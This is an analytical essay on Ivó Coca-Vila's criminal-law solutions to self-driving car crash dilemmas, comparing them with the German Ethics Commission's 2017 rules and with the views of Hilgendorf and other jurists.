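# Ivó Coca-Vila in the German and Spanish legal debate on self-driving car dilemmas

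## The law of necessity and Coca-Vila's article of January 2017

A crash algorithm is the set of instructions that fixes in advance how a self-driving car behaves once it can no longer avoid all harm. The brakes may fail, or a pedestrian may step out too late for the car to stop, and every manoeuvre still possible will injure or kill somebody. To decide which one the programmer should choose, criminal lawyers in Germany and Spain draw on much older rules about when a person in an emergency may save himself or somebody else by harming a third person.

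In *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, Coca-Vila (2017) turned those rules into guidelines for programmers. The article appeared online on 5 January 2017, five months before a German government commission reported on the same problem, and in print in *Criminal Law and Philosophy* in 2018. Suarez (2023) cites a Spanish version, *Coches autopilotados en situaciones de necesidad*. Coca-Vila, a Spanish criminal lawyer then working at the University of Freiburg, applied the theory from his 2016 book on the collision of duties, *La colisión de deberes*, which deals with situations where a person has two legal duties and can fulfil only one.

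### Necessity in German and Spanish law

German criminal law separates justification from excuse. A justified act is lawful, while an excused act remains unlawful even though the person who did it escapes blame and punishment. Because the German Code allows self-defence only against an unlawful attack, a victim may fight off an attacker who has an excuse, but not one whose act is justified.

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code contains the general justification for emergencies. A person may harm someone else's interests to avert a present danger to life, limb, liberty, property or another legal interest if there is no other way to avert it and the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed. This weighing depends on the kind of interest on each side and the degree of danger to it. Under the section's second sentence, the act must also be an adequate means of averting the danger.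 The section clearly justifies a hiker who pulls down a mountain hut to avoid freezing to death, but not someone who kills one person to save another, because the two lives weigh the same.

Section 35 of the Code provides an excuse for people in that second position. It covers dangers to life, limb or liberty that threaten the person acting, a relative or someone close. The classic example is the shipwrecked sailor of Carneades, who kills his companion to get the only plank. His act is still wrong, but he is not punished for it.

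A programmer can hardly rely on section 35. He is in no danger, he does not know who will be in the car, and he decides at a desk, perhaps years before the crash. Coca-Vila argues that when a human drives, a court can avoid ruling on which death was the right one. It can attribute the driver's swerve to instinct, or find the act unlawful but excuse the driver. This is not possible with software, because someone has to specify beforehand which outcome is lawful.

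Spanish law deals with necessity in a single provision, Article 20.5 of the Penal Code (BOE, 1995). It exempts from criminal liability a person who injures another's legal interest, or breaches a duty, to avoid harm to himself or someone else. The harm caused must not be greater than the harm avoided, the person must not have provoked the emergency intentionally, and his office or post must not oblige him to sacrifice himself. As worded, the Spanish threshold is lower than that of Germany's Section 34, which requires the protected interest to substantially outweigh the one harmed. Article 20.5 applies even when the two harms are equal, but its wording does not settle whether the act is then lawful or only excused.

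Article 20.5 also lacks the German clause on adequate means. Tuñón Corti (2024), *Estado de necesidad agresivo justificante y adecuación*, examines this gap through the case of a doctor who saves a surgeon by forcibly taking a kidney from a patient who has refused to donate it. The surgeon will go on to save at least ten other people. Weighing alone would seem to clear the doctor, but a widespread view in both countries is that he is punishable. Tuñón Corti argues that adequacy is an unwritten requirement in Spain too, and she interprets it as a limit on using people as means. If she is right, Spanish and German law differ less in substance than in wording.

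Criminal lawyers also distinguish two kinds of necessity by who is harmed. In aggressive necessity, someone averts a danger by harming a person who has nothing to do with it, which is lawful only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed. In defensive necessity, the person harmed is partly responsible for the danger, for instance through carelessness, and the act is lawful unless the interest saved is substantially less important than the one harmed. If the act saves one life and takes another, the interests are equal, so it is unlawful in aggressive necessity and lawful in defensive necessity.

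The German ruling closest to the car cases is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), which concerned hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The court declared that power void, both because the constitution did not let the federation use military weapons for such a task and because the power violated the right to life and the human dignity of the innocent people on board, whom the state would be killing as a means to save others. It made no difference that they would probably die anyway, since the protection of a life does not depend on how much of it is left. The objection from dignity did not apply if only the attackers were on board, because they would be answering for their own actions.

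The Federal Constitutional Court limited what a legislator may authorise, but expressly left open how criminal law would judge a minister who gave the order to shoot anyway or a pilot who carried it out. Coca-Vila argues from the defences in criminal law and does not build on this ruling, but two of its ideas recur throughout his article. The first is that saving more people does not make it lawful to kill an innocent person, and the second is that responsibility for a danger changes what others may do to the person responsible.

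### The selfish car and the utilitarian car

Before giving his own solutions, Coca-Vila rejects two others. One is a car that always protects its occupant. Defenders of this rule, such as Nick Belay, regard self-preservation as morally neutral and socially accepted. They also argue that if people refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, self-driving cars will not spread and the expected fall in accidents (Coca-Vila cites 90%) will not happen. Coca-Vila replies that one person's wish to survive, however understandable, is no reason to take away another person's rights, and that the rule becomes contradictory once everyone in the same crash follows it.

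Coca-Vila responds to the worry about buyers by saying that the legislator can fix the algorithms for everyone, and that people will become less afraid of a car that kills its passenger for the good of society if the rules are not utilitarian. This only partly answers the worry, because the occupant still sometimes dies under his rules, and a buyer may not care much whether the reason was social utility or the pedestrian's rights.

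The other candidate is the car that minimises total harm. Coca-Vila counts the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf among its supporters. They contend that the principle of the lesser evil already governs conflicts between humans, and that computers can calculate the lesser evil faster and more reliably than any driver. Coca-Vila doubts these calculations because nobody has settled which factors to weigh or how to convert them into a common unit. If weighing yields only rough guidelines, as some of its own theorists concede, it is of little use to software that needs a definite answer.

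Coca-Vila's main objection is to adding up different people's interests at all, which philosophers call aggregation. A person may well prefer losing their car to suffering a serious injury, he argues, but it does not follow that the law should take their car to save a stranger. A trade-off within one life makes sense because the same person gains and loses. A trade-off between people presupposes a larger being, "society", that owns everyone's interests and wants the best total, and a liberal legal system recognises no such owner. Existing law also fits badly with aggregation, since owners may destroy their property on a whim and the law punishes intentional harm more severely than negligent harm of the same size.

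The wording of section 34 gives Coca-Vila some support. It requires the protected interest to outweigh the harmed one substantially, whereas a pure lesser-evil rule would accept any difference, however small. Article 20.5 supports him much less, because it requires only that the harm caused be no greater than the harm avoided.

Coca-Vila replaces both programmes with two principles, autonomy and solidarity. Autonomy means that people organise their own lives, answer for the dangers they cause and bear the misfortunes that happen to strike them. He expresses the last point with a maxim of Roman private law, *casum sentit dominus*, "the owner bears the accident". The dominus is the person who must bear a misfortune unless the law gives a reason to shift it to someone else. Solidarity is the exception, and obliges people to put up with small intrusions for the sake of others in serious need.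 On his account, aggressive necessity is lawful because of this limited duty, not because of any overall gain.

### The pavement and the ten pedestrians

In the first dilemma the brakes fail, and the car can save its only occupant by mounting the pavement, where it will certainly kill a pedestrian. The rule of aggressive necessity applies because the pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger. One life does not substantially outweigh another, and the occupant is the dominus, so the car may not mount the pavement, even though he has done nothing to deserve his fate.

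The second dilemma adds numbers and fault. About ten young adults run recklessly across a city street in front of a car travelling at the correct speed. The car can swerve onto the hard shoulder, but it would almost certainly kill an elderly cyclist there. The passenger is safe either way. Coca-Vila treats this as a collision of duties, because there is a duty not to run over the cyclist and a duty not to run over the ten, and only one can be met. The answer then depends on which side has the better right against the other.

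The ten are not attackers, so self-defence does not apply. But they caused the conflict by negligently breaking a traffic rule, so this is a case of defensive necessity: the car may redirect the danger to them unless the cyclist's interest is substantially less important than theirs. Coca-Vila measures an interest by the kind of good at stake, the extent of the threatened harm and its probability. He compares the cyclist only with each individual member of the group, and in that comparison all three factors are equal. He sees no reason why the old cyclist's right to be safe should shrink because more people joined in creating the danger. A drowning man does not lose his claim to rescue because a thousand bathers would like to avoid jellyfish stings. Age does not count either, since lives cannot be ranked. The car must therefore steer towards the ten and spare the cyclist.

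This is the result that conflicts most with counting lives, and the recklessness of the ten people makes it easier to accept. But the result probably does not depend on their recklessness. If they had been crossing lawfully, the cyclist would have been an outsider like the pedestrian on the pavement, and because lives may not be added together, the ten could not substantially outweigh his.

### The emergency lane and the search for the dominus

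In the third dilemma, a passenger will die unless the car enters an emergency braking lane, the strip meant for vehicles that cannot stop. If it does, it will certainly kill two children playing in the sand there. According to Coca-Vila, most continental criminal lawyers would readily conclude that the car may not turn, because the danger threatens the passenger and the children are blameless. He concludes that it may turn, by questioning the assumption that the passenger is the dominus, the person who must bear the danger.

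Under the usual physical test, the dominus is whoever the danger would hit if nobody intervened. Coca-Vila replaces this with a three-stage test.

1. Establish what injury the danger will foreseeably cause.
2. Add the lawful conduct open to everyone near the danger, if that conduct is foreseeable and neutral, meaning that it follows an existing plan or is an ordinary use of one's own freedom.
3. Only then identify the dominus, who is the person the danger reaches after all that conduct has taken its course.

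Coca-Vila applies the test to a runaway lorry. Its driver has lost control and is rolling downhill towards a man parking his SUV. Two children are playing ball in the road behind the SUV. The man has seen them, but he accelerates away, and the lorry kills them. Had he stayed, he and the lorry driver would have been seriously injured, but nobody would have died. On the physical view, the man was the dominus and shifted his misfortune onto the children, so he is guilty of an unjustified double homicide. Coca-Vila thinks that many people rightly find this conclusion unacceptable. Under his test, the lorry is heading for the SUV (stage one), but the man is free to drive his own car away (stage two). The children are therefore the ones in danger from the start (stage three), and they have no right to use his car as a shield.

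Coca-Vila argues that the emergency lane works the same way. It exists to receive cars without brakes, so a car that turns into it is carrying out a plan that existed before the emergency. The children in the sand, however innocent, are therefore the domini of the misfortune. They could shift it back onto the passenger only by invoking aggressive necessity, which fails because two lives do not substantially outweigh one. The car may therefore enter the lane, and Coca-Vila writes that it must.

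The lorry example differs from the third dilemma because the man in the SUV only withdraws and someone else's vehicle kills, whereas in the dilemma the passenger's own car runs the children over. Coca-Vila has a closer example, in which a signalman follows the railway's contingency plan and switches a train onto a side track to prevent a head-on collision, although a disoriented passenger is standing there. The more the result depends on such a plan, the more it matters what counts as one, and his standard is loose. The plan need not create a legal duty, as long as people generally expect the manoeuvre. He admits that the line is hard to draw, and suggests that motorway lanes create such expectations, while a car that can steer freely into any of several pedestrians on an open road makes all of them domini.

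The 2006 judgment is a further difficulty, because Coca-Vila wants the legislator to set the algorithms, and a statute with this rule would approve in advance the death of two innocent children. The judges held that shooting down a plane treated its passengers as objects, even though shooting down an empty plane would have served the people on the ground just as well. That reasoning would weaken the reply that the car does not use the children as a means because an empty lane would serve its passenger just as well. Whether the reasoning extends from the armed forces to private cars is a separate question.

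### The lottery

The German jurist Harro Otto devised the fourth dilemma in the early 1970s for a car with a human driver. A careless pedestrian steps into the road. If the car brakes, a motorcyclist who is following too closely will hit its rear window and die. If it doesn't brake, it will kill the pedestrian. Under the prevailing rule, a duty not to act takes priority over an equally weighty duty to act, so the car would have to keep going and kill the pedestrian. Coca-Vila rejects this rule, arguing that any command can be rephrased as a prohibition and that a mother who starves her child is as guilty as one who strangles it.

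Without the rule, nothing separates the two victims. Both were careless, both stand to lose their lives, and the danger to one cannot be understood without the danger to the other. They form a community of danger, a group facing the same danger in which saving some means losing others, and both are domini. Coca-Vila compares them to two drowning children whose father can reach only one. The father acts lawfully whichever child he saves, and braking and not braking are likewise both lawful.

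When the legal criteria don't settle the choice between victims, Coca-Vila wants the car to choose at random. A lottery treats the victims as equals and keeps out a programmer's prejudices, for example against immigrants. Unlike a human driver, a computer has time to draw lots, and because it draws and acts in one step, nobody can tamper with the outcome. He acknowledges the objection that justice is too serious to leave to chance, and answers that no better criterion remains.

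Suppose there are two pedestrians and one motorcyclist. Some philosophers, including John Broome, favour a weighted lottery, which would give the pedestrians a two-in-three chance of being saved together. Coca-Vila sees no obligation to weight the lottery and keeps the odds even. As with the cyclist, he argues that nobody can explain to the motorcyclist why his chance should drop from a half to a third just because there are two people on the other side instead of one.

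If either one person or two must die, an even lottery results in 1.5 deaths on average, a lottery weighted by group size in about 1.33, and always saving the larger group in 1. If the choice is between one person and a hundred, the averages are 50.5, about 2, and 1. Coca-Vila's premises commit him to the even lottery in each case, and a reader who finds an average of 50.5 deaths intolerable has a reason to doubt those premises.

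### The helmet

In the last dilemma, a car on a motorway is about to hit and kill a motorcyclist without a helmet. It can change lanes and hit another motorcyclist, who is wearing a helmet and modern protective gear and would suffer mild injuries. The car's occupant is safe either way. A lottery does not decide this case, because the lanes create expectations about where the car will go. The rider without a helmet is the dominus and the other rider is an outsider, so hitting the second rider would have to be justified by aggressive necessity.

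Saving the first rider's life would normally justify giving the other a few bruises, but the first rider broke the law by not wearing a helmet. Coca-Vila considers three ways to handle this. Ignoring the missing helmet would be unfair to the careful rider, who would be hit only because the other man had made himself more vulnerable. Treating both men as if they wore helmets would make their interests equal and condemn the careless one to death, which leaves too little room for solidarity. Coca-Vila settles on the third option, a reduced right of necessity. Someone who is at fault for exposing himself to a worse injury can pass the harm on only if the interest saved is *vastly* greater than the one harmed, instead of "substantially" greater, as is ordinarily required.

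The car must therefore hit the rider with the helmet if he will suffer only slight injuries that heal. If he would break a bone, the car may not hit him, and the rider without the helmet dies. Coca-Vila does not think this rewards carelessness much, since riding without a helmet remains punishable and the injured rider can claim compensation from the rider who was spared.

This result is the least secure of the five. Coca-Vila gives no argument for drawing the line at a fracture, and the software would have to predict, at motorway speed, whether a collision will bruise a man or break his leg. He had complained that weighing interests gives programmers only guidelines when they need answers, and the step from "substantially" to "vastly" greater is open to the same complaint.

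## The Ethics Commission's report of June 2017 compared with Coca-Vila's solutions

The German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. It first met on 30 September 2016 and published 20 rules in June 2017, with a discussion of what its members had and had not settled. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The 13 other members included academics from law, philosophy and technology, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the German automobile club, the head of the federation of consumer organisations and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Hilgendorf led the working group on situations of unavoidable harm.

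The Commission did not cite Coca-Vila's article. Neither its footnote on the dilemma literature, which lists Hilgendorf, Jan Joerden and several others, nor its 29-item bibliography includes him. The article and the report address the same problem independently. The Commission did not discuss Coca-Vila's five cases, so most of what follows about those cases is inferred from the Commission's rules.

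### Rules 7, 8 and 9

Rule 7 gives human life top priority and requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The Commission recognized that this could cause wider harm, such as an oil spill from a damaged road tanker or the loss of a city's electricity. It adopted the rule anyway because cars can follow it with current technology and it offers the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases. Coca-Vila does not use a fixed ranking like this. Under his principles, a car could probably not destroy a stranger's house to save its passenger from a bruise, because the passenger's interest would have to substantially outweigh the owner's.

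According to the Commission's Rule 8, decisions between one life and another depend on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, so nobody can clearly standardise them or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, though perhaps without blame. A court makes that judgement afterwards, considering the special circumstances, and the Commission doubts that a programmer can turn it into a general rule beforehand. Coca-Vila starts from the same difference between drivers and programmers but concludes that somebody has to lay down the lawful outcome in advance.

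The Commission illustrates its worry with a car on a hillside road where several children are playing. A human driver could choose for himself whether to drive over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a fully automated car, a programmer makes that choice for him. The Commission objects that even if the programmer chooses correctly, the passenger no longer decides about his own life, and that a state that prescribed the choice would be acting paternalistically. The Commission offers no solution to the case. Coca-Vila sees less of a problem, since he wants the legislator to set the algorithms for everyone and doesn't think a passenger's wishes can change the passenger's duties to others.

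Rule 9 consists of four statements:

1. Any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, is strictly prohibited.
2. It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another.
3. General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
4. Those involved in generating mobility risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

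The second and third statements are hard to combine, because a car that steers towards the smaller group seems to do what the second forbids. The German word for "justifiable" in the text is *vertretbar*, meaning defensible, not the technical term for a justification in criminal law. The Bundesregierung (2017), Germany's federal government, summarised the rule in an action plan it sent to parliament that August. The government read the third statement as subject to the other three, so that reducing the number of people harmed might be defensible only within those narrow limits. This gives the other three statements priority, but leaves it unclear how far the number of people harmed can still affect the decision.

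The number of lives might matter when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many the car can save. The Commission wrote that it would seem reasonable to demand the option in which the fewest people die, but its members could not agree on this in every respect and recommended further studies.

### The five dilemmas under the Commission's rules

| Dilemma | Coca-Vila's result | Result under the Commission's rules (inferred) |
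|---|---|---|
| Passenger or pedestrian on the pavement | The car stays off the pavement and the passenger dies | The same |
| Ten reckless pedestrians or an elderly cyclist | The car hits the ten | No clear answer |
| Passenger or two children in the emergency lane | The car enters the lane and kills the children | The car stays out of the lane |
| Careless pedestrian or motorcyclist following too closely | The car chooses at random | No general rule |
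| Motorcyclist without a helmet or one with a helmet | The car hits the rider with the helmet, but only if his injuries are slight | Probably the rider with the helmet, even if he breaks a bone |

Coca-Vila and the Commission even give similar reasons in the pavement case. Coca-Vila stresses that the pedestrian takes no part in road traffic, and adds in a footnote that a passenger who chooses to travel by car accepts the consequences of a hazardous activity. The Commission holds that nobody has to sacrifice his life for others just because he uses a car, so self-protection does not automatically come second. But it does not allow the passenger to save himself at the expense of someone who has no part in the risk.

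The same principle conflicts most sharply with Coca-Vila's solution in the emergency lane case. The fourth statement of rule 9 appears to protect the children in the sand because, unlike the passenger, they do not help to create the risks of driving. But under Coca-Vila's test for the dominus, the children were in danger from the start. The rule's wording makes it difficult to reconcile the two by treating anybody who enters a lane built for runaway vehicles as "involved", because it concerns involvement in generating mobility risks and the children generate none.

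In the case of the ten pedestrians and the cyclist, it is unclear who counts as involved. The ten are on foot, and the cyclist takes part in traffic but poses little danger to anyone. None of the three rules mentions a victim's fault. The Commission comes closest to doing so in a passage about saving as many "innocent people" as possible, on which its members disagreed. That phrase might exclude people who ran recklessly into the road, or it might only mean people who are not attacking anyone.

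Coca-Vila and the Commission both reject the idea that a young life is worth more than an old one. But Coca-Vila allows the software to consider age when predicting injuries, since the same impact may kill an elderly person and not a young athlete. The Commission's Rule 9 forbids "any distinction" based on age or physical constitution. Read literally, the rule would stop the software from using that information even to predict who is likely to die.

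The Commission's rules do not include a lottery. If Otto's case had two pedestrians and one motorcyclist, the Commission's disputed passage would favour the pedestrians, whereas Coca-Vila would still give each side an equal chance. But it is doubtful that the passage applies to this case. It would clearly cover another of Coca-Vila's examples, in which a hot-air balloon will crash with everyone on board unless the captain throws two people out to save the other ten, because all of them are in danger before he acts. The motorcyclist behind the car, by contrast, is physically safe unless the car brakes, and he belongs to a community of danger only because Coca-Vila assesses the danger in legal terms.

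The missing helmet is not a personal feature like those listed in rule 9, so the software could perhaps take it into account. The priority of life and the Commission's view that programmers might rank death as worse than injury both favour hitting the rider with the helmet, even if he breaks a leg. However, the Commission requires such programming to reduce the risk to everyone equally, and software that targets riders with helmets would have trouble meeting that condition.

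### An airbag or a lawful killing

These differences stem from a disagreement about how the law can classify an unavoidable death. The Commission classifies every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. The German word is *Unrecht*, which criminal lawyers use for conduct that has no legal justification. This creates a problem for manufacturers, who know when they sell the cars that some of them will kill somebody.

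The Commission responds by comparing the software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise such risks. Criminal lawyers call this a permitted risk, meaning that the law tolerates a dangerous activity as long as those engaged in it take proper care. Brian Valerius explains the idea in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität*, edited by Hilgendorf (2017), and notes that the hard part is often determining exactly what care the law requires.

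That difficulty is especially serious for crash algorithms. An algorithm that steers towards one motorcyclist to spare another has worked as designed, whereas an airbag that kills has malfunctioned. More careful engineering can make both kinds of accident rarer, but it does not determine which rider the programmer should choose to hit. If a careful manufacturer must choose well between the riders, somebody has to decide what counts as a good choice, and the Commission called that question impossible to standardise.

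Coca-Vila assumes that every dilemma has a legally acceptable outcome, so nobody who follows the right rule needs to be excused afterwards. On his view, the parents of the children in the emergency lane would have to be told that the car killed their children lawfully. Under the Commission's approach, the children suffered a wrong, even if there is nobody to punish for it. Some readers will think this description more honest, but it is of little help to a programmer, who would learn only that every option is wrong and that he should have been careful.

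### The argument from equal risk reduction

The Commission nevertheless gives one argument for counting lives. Nobody knows who will be in a crash when engineers write the software. If a program that minimises casualties lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in everyone's interest, including that of the person it eventually kills. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It concludes that such programming could be compatible with human dignity, and distinguishes it from the 2006 aircraft case, in which the victims would already be known.

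The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had already discussed a program of this kind in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016). In their article, the car weighs potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. Von Ungern-Sternberg's *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (2019) summarises their reasoning as follows. A moral rule must serve the interests that everyone affected has before a crash, and a rule that reduces deaths meets this requirement because it improves each person's chance of not dying in one. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also discuss the dangers of using victims as instruments, raising the risk for particular groups and creating bad incentives. Nida-Rümelin spoke to the Commission about dilemmas in January 2017, and the Commission's footnote cites their article.

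Frank Peter Schuster, a criminal lawyer in Würzburg, turned the same thought into a question about liability. *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht der Automobilhersteller* (Schuster 2016), presented at a conference in May 2016, compares the programmer with a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon away from a crowded train and onto a siding, where it kills several workers. The official took away the workers' secure position on the siding, but nobody has such a position yet when the programmer writes the code. The distinction between acting and letting things happen doesn't help either, since the programmer is acting whether he tells the car to turn or to go straight on.

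Schuster observed that at this point it is better for each member of society if the car favours larger groups, and asked whether this prevents the law from attributing the later death to the programmer. He replied to the objection that programmers could refuse to write crash algorithms by saying that Germany would then continue to have 3,475 road deaths a year, the figure for 2015. His conclusion about attribution would mean that the death is not legally the programmer's doing, whereas Coca-Vila accepts that it is and looks for a right that justifies causing it.

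The strength of the argument depends on how likely each person is to be in the smaller or the larger group. In an invented example, a region has 30,000 inhabitants and ten unavoidable crashes a year. In each crash, the car must kill either one person or a group of three. An even lottery results in two deaths per crash on average, or 20 a year, while always saving the larger group results in ten a year.

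| Each person's yearly risk of death | Even lottery | Larger group always saved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to be in any position | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 7,500 cyclists, who always ride alone | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 750 |
| 22,500 pedestrians, who always walk in threes | 1 in 1,500 | None |

In the first row, everyone's risk halves and the argument works as intended. The other two rows describe a region with the same number of crashes and deaths, but the lone victim is always a cyclist. Total deaths still fall from 20 to 10, but the cyclists' risk doubles, so it would be false to tell them that the program is in their interest.

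Real traffic presumably falls between these cases. People who often travel alone, by bicycle or on foot at night, would gain less than families in cars, and some might lose. The answer also depends on the comparison. If human drivers had exposed everybody to a risk of 1 in 500, even the cyclists would be safer than before at 1 in 750, although a lottery would have protected them better. The Commission does not specify the level from which risks must fall. Its phrase "in equal measure" seems to require more than that nobody ends up worse off, and few real programs would satisfy it if it were taken strictly.

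In the helmet case, the program more clearly fails the condition. If it always hits the better-protected rider, it shifts danger onto people who wear helmets, and they can foresee this when they buy one. Coca-Vila's concern for the careful rider leads to the same conclusion.

Coca-Vila's refusal to add up lives probably does not by itself defeat the argument where risks fall equally. Each inhabitant in the first row compares two risks to his own life and prefers the smaller, which is the sort of trade-off within one life that Coca-Vila regards as rational. Nobody has to give anything up for a larger being called society. Coca-Vila also recognises that the programmer cannot know who the victims will be, and writes that this makes it easier to legitimise solutions in emergencies. But he judges each case from the position of the people in the crash, and does not consider what they would have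 chosen before it.

Coca-Vila's defence of the lottery makes this harder to maintain, because he argues partly that any rational agent would agree to such a procedure. A rational agent who does not know whether he will be the lone motorcyclist or one of the two pedestrians would do better to agree to a rule that saves the two. Coca-Vila could reply that only the agreement of the actual victims counts, and they know which side they are on. He could add that a rule may be in a person's interest even if that person has not consented to die under it.

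Another reason to be wary of the argument is that it would justify killing people for their organs. If illness strikes at random, a scheme that kills one healthy person by lot and gives the organs to five patients also lowers everyone's risk of death. The Commission would certainly reject this scheme. It expressly refuses to conclude from the vaccination comparison that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it denies that anyone has a duty of solidarity to die for others. But a car programmed to minimise casualties is programmed to kill one person on the left rather than three on the right. The Commission needs to explain how distributing a risk differs from sacrificing a person, and it does not.

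### Human dignity and the government's plan

Von Ungern-Sternberg, a professor of public law in Trier, tries to distinguish crash algorithms from a power to shoot down an aircraft. Such a power directly curtails the passengers' right to life, she argues, whereas a crash algorithm distributes the risks of driving so as to protect life as far as possible. The state already distributes risks in this way when it sets the criteria for allocating donor organs. For each criterion, she asks whether it treats people as mere means or ranks some lives below others.

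Personal features fail this test as grounds for deciding who should live. But she permits the software to use age and sex to predict injuries, as Coca-Vila does, because otherwise it could not give priority to preventing deaths. A general preference for the passenger also fails. A human driver may have an excuse for saving himself, but someone in a self-driving car resembles a train passenger, who cannot influence the course of an accident. Saving the greater number passes the test, because the aim of reducing deaths respects everyone's equal right to life and chance determines whether a person is in the larger or smaller group. Chance would not determine this for the cyclists in the example above, so her argument has the same limit as the Commission's.

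Von Ungern-Sternberg also considers Coca-Vila's main criteria compatible with dignity. She would allow a lottery, or a rule that puts the burden on whoever broke a traffic rule, although she doubts that a car could reliably detect the breach and assign it to the right person. Another permissible rule would keep the car on its own roadway, much as rails confine a train, which would protect the pedestrian on the pavement. In the emergency lane case, the result would depend on whether the legislator counted the lane as part of the roadway. A statute that did so would give Coca-Vila a firmer basis than his appeal to what people generally expect. On her view, the constitution permits all these criteria but requires none of them, so human dignity provides no basis for choosing between his programme and one that counts lives, and she wants parliament to make that choice.

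The Commission's report paved the way for the German Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, as Kirchmair (2023) notes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. In its action plan of August 2017, the German government promised a legal framework that would make the principles for unavoidable accidents binding on programmers. It named three: cars must avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people always comes before preventing damage to property, and any distinction by personal features is prohibited. The list did not mention the number of victims or people who are not involved in the risk, and the government left dilemmas to further study with the support of a public institution. None of the three principles decides any of Coca-Vila's five cases.

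## Hilgendorf and other criminal lawyers, 2015 to 2019

Coca-Vila cites several German criminal lawyers who wrote about necessity or self-driving cars before him, among them Hilgendorf, Jan Joerden and Armin Engländer. None of them was replying to him. Hilgendorf signed the foreword to the volume containing his own and Joerden's chapters in November 2016, two months before Coca-Vila's article appeared, and Engländer's article also dates from 2016. Mitsch's *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren* (2018) and Wörner's *Der Weichensteller 4.0* (2019) do not mention him. A Brazilian volume of 2019 includes texts by Coca-Vila and by German authors, but readers have to compare the texts to see how far those authors agree with him.

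### What Coca-Vila attributes to Hilgendorf

Coca-Vila counts Hilgendorf among the supporters of the lesser evil, relying on page 23 of Hilgendorf's 2015 essay *Recht und autonome Maschinen*, which he cites in two footnotes, one for the principle itself and one for the claim that cars must follow the same principle as humans. He also writes that this approach requires the car to hit the elderly cyclist to save the ten pedestrians. He does not attribute that result to Hilgendorf, but a reader could easily think he does.

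Hilgendorf's 2017 chapter, *Autonomes Fahren im Dilemma*, argues instead that the principle of the lesser evil cannot justify killing an innocent person. Hilgendorf does regard it as a general principle of German law, with section 34 as its most important expression. A car must therefore swerve around injured people on the road even if it wrecks a parked car, whatever the parked car is worth. In his main example, three people have been thrown from a car and lie badly hurt on the road, while a fourth has reached the roadside and is leaning against a post. An approaching car can only hit the three or the one. In Hilgendorf's view, section 34 would not justify killing the man at the post, because neither three lives nor even 100,000 substantially outweigh one.

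Hilgendorf derives this from the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, which made the individual and his dignity the central value of the legal order after the crimes of the Nazi period. Coca-Vila reaches the same conclusion from the rights that individuals have against each other. Both deny that a person may be sacrificed for the good of a larger whole, so Coca-Vila's main objection to the lesser evil does not apply to Hilgendorf's version in cases like this one.

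Hilgendorf holds that killing the man at the post and killing the three are both wrong, but that one wrong can be greater than another and the law can demand the smaller one. He calls this *Abstufung im Unrecht* (degrees of wrong) and refers to page 26 of his 2015 essay, three pages after the passage that Coca-Vila cites.

### Numbers in a shared danger

Hilgendorf argues for degrees of wrong with two invented programmers. One hates people and writes an algorithm that always kills as many as possible. The other thinks that lives cannot be counted, and so has cars minimise deaths south of the river Main and maximise them north of it. If numbers made no difference, Hilgendorf says, nobody could object to either programmer. This doesn't quite follow. He concedes in a footnote that much of the objection to the second programmer comes from treating people unequally according to where they are.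 Coca-Vila could say something similar about the first, since a program that always kills the larger group denies its members the equal chance that a lottery would give them. The examples show that it is wrong to seek out the larger group, but a lottery doesn't do that either.

Hilgendorf has better support in existing law. A court may punish a killer more severely for several victims than for one. If the police have two equally effective ways to intervene, they must choose one that endangers a single bystander over one that endangers five. Hilgendorf also suggests that a lifeguard who can save either one child or a group of three ought to save the group, although he notes that criminal lawyers have not settled the question. Coca-Vila disagrees. He thinks a lifeguard who can save either two people in one place or one in another may choose freely, because the presence of the second person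 does not change the position of the one who is alone.

Hilgendorf takes the number of victims into account only in what he calls a symmetrical community of danger, where everyone was already in equal danger. In one example, three children jump in front of a car in a narrow street. The car can go straight on and kill all three, steer right and kill two, or steer left and kill one. Hilgendorf wants it to steer left. He finds a random choice perhaps defensible but unconvincing, because it might kill all three. A lottery on Coca-Vila's principles would presumably exclude going straight on, since the car would breach two duties when it could fulfil at least one. Hilgendorf and Coca-Vila would still disagree about whether the child on the left should have the same chance as the two on the right.

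For Hilgendorf, the number of people who would die does not count unless they were all already in the same danger. The car approaching the accident must stay on course and kill the three injured people, because turning towards the man at the post would redistribute the chances of survival. Hilgendorf admits that public morality is not entirely clear here. Coca-Vila lists him as a supporter of the lesser evil, although in this case he would let three people die to spare one.

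Hilgendorf would probably also agree with Coca-Vila that the car should hit the ten pedestrians and spare the cyclist, but because the car was originally heading for the pedestrians, not because they were careless. The original course is debatable, since the car has already begun to swerve when it detects the cyclist. If the cyclist were in the car's path and the people who had carelessly caused the emergency stood to one side, the car would turn towards them under Coca-Vila's rule, but probably not under Hilgendorf's. He counts everyone as innocent except people with a special duty to bear danger, such as attackers, soldiers and rescuers, so a careless pedestrian seems to count as innocent too.

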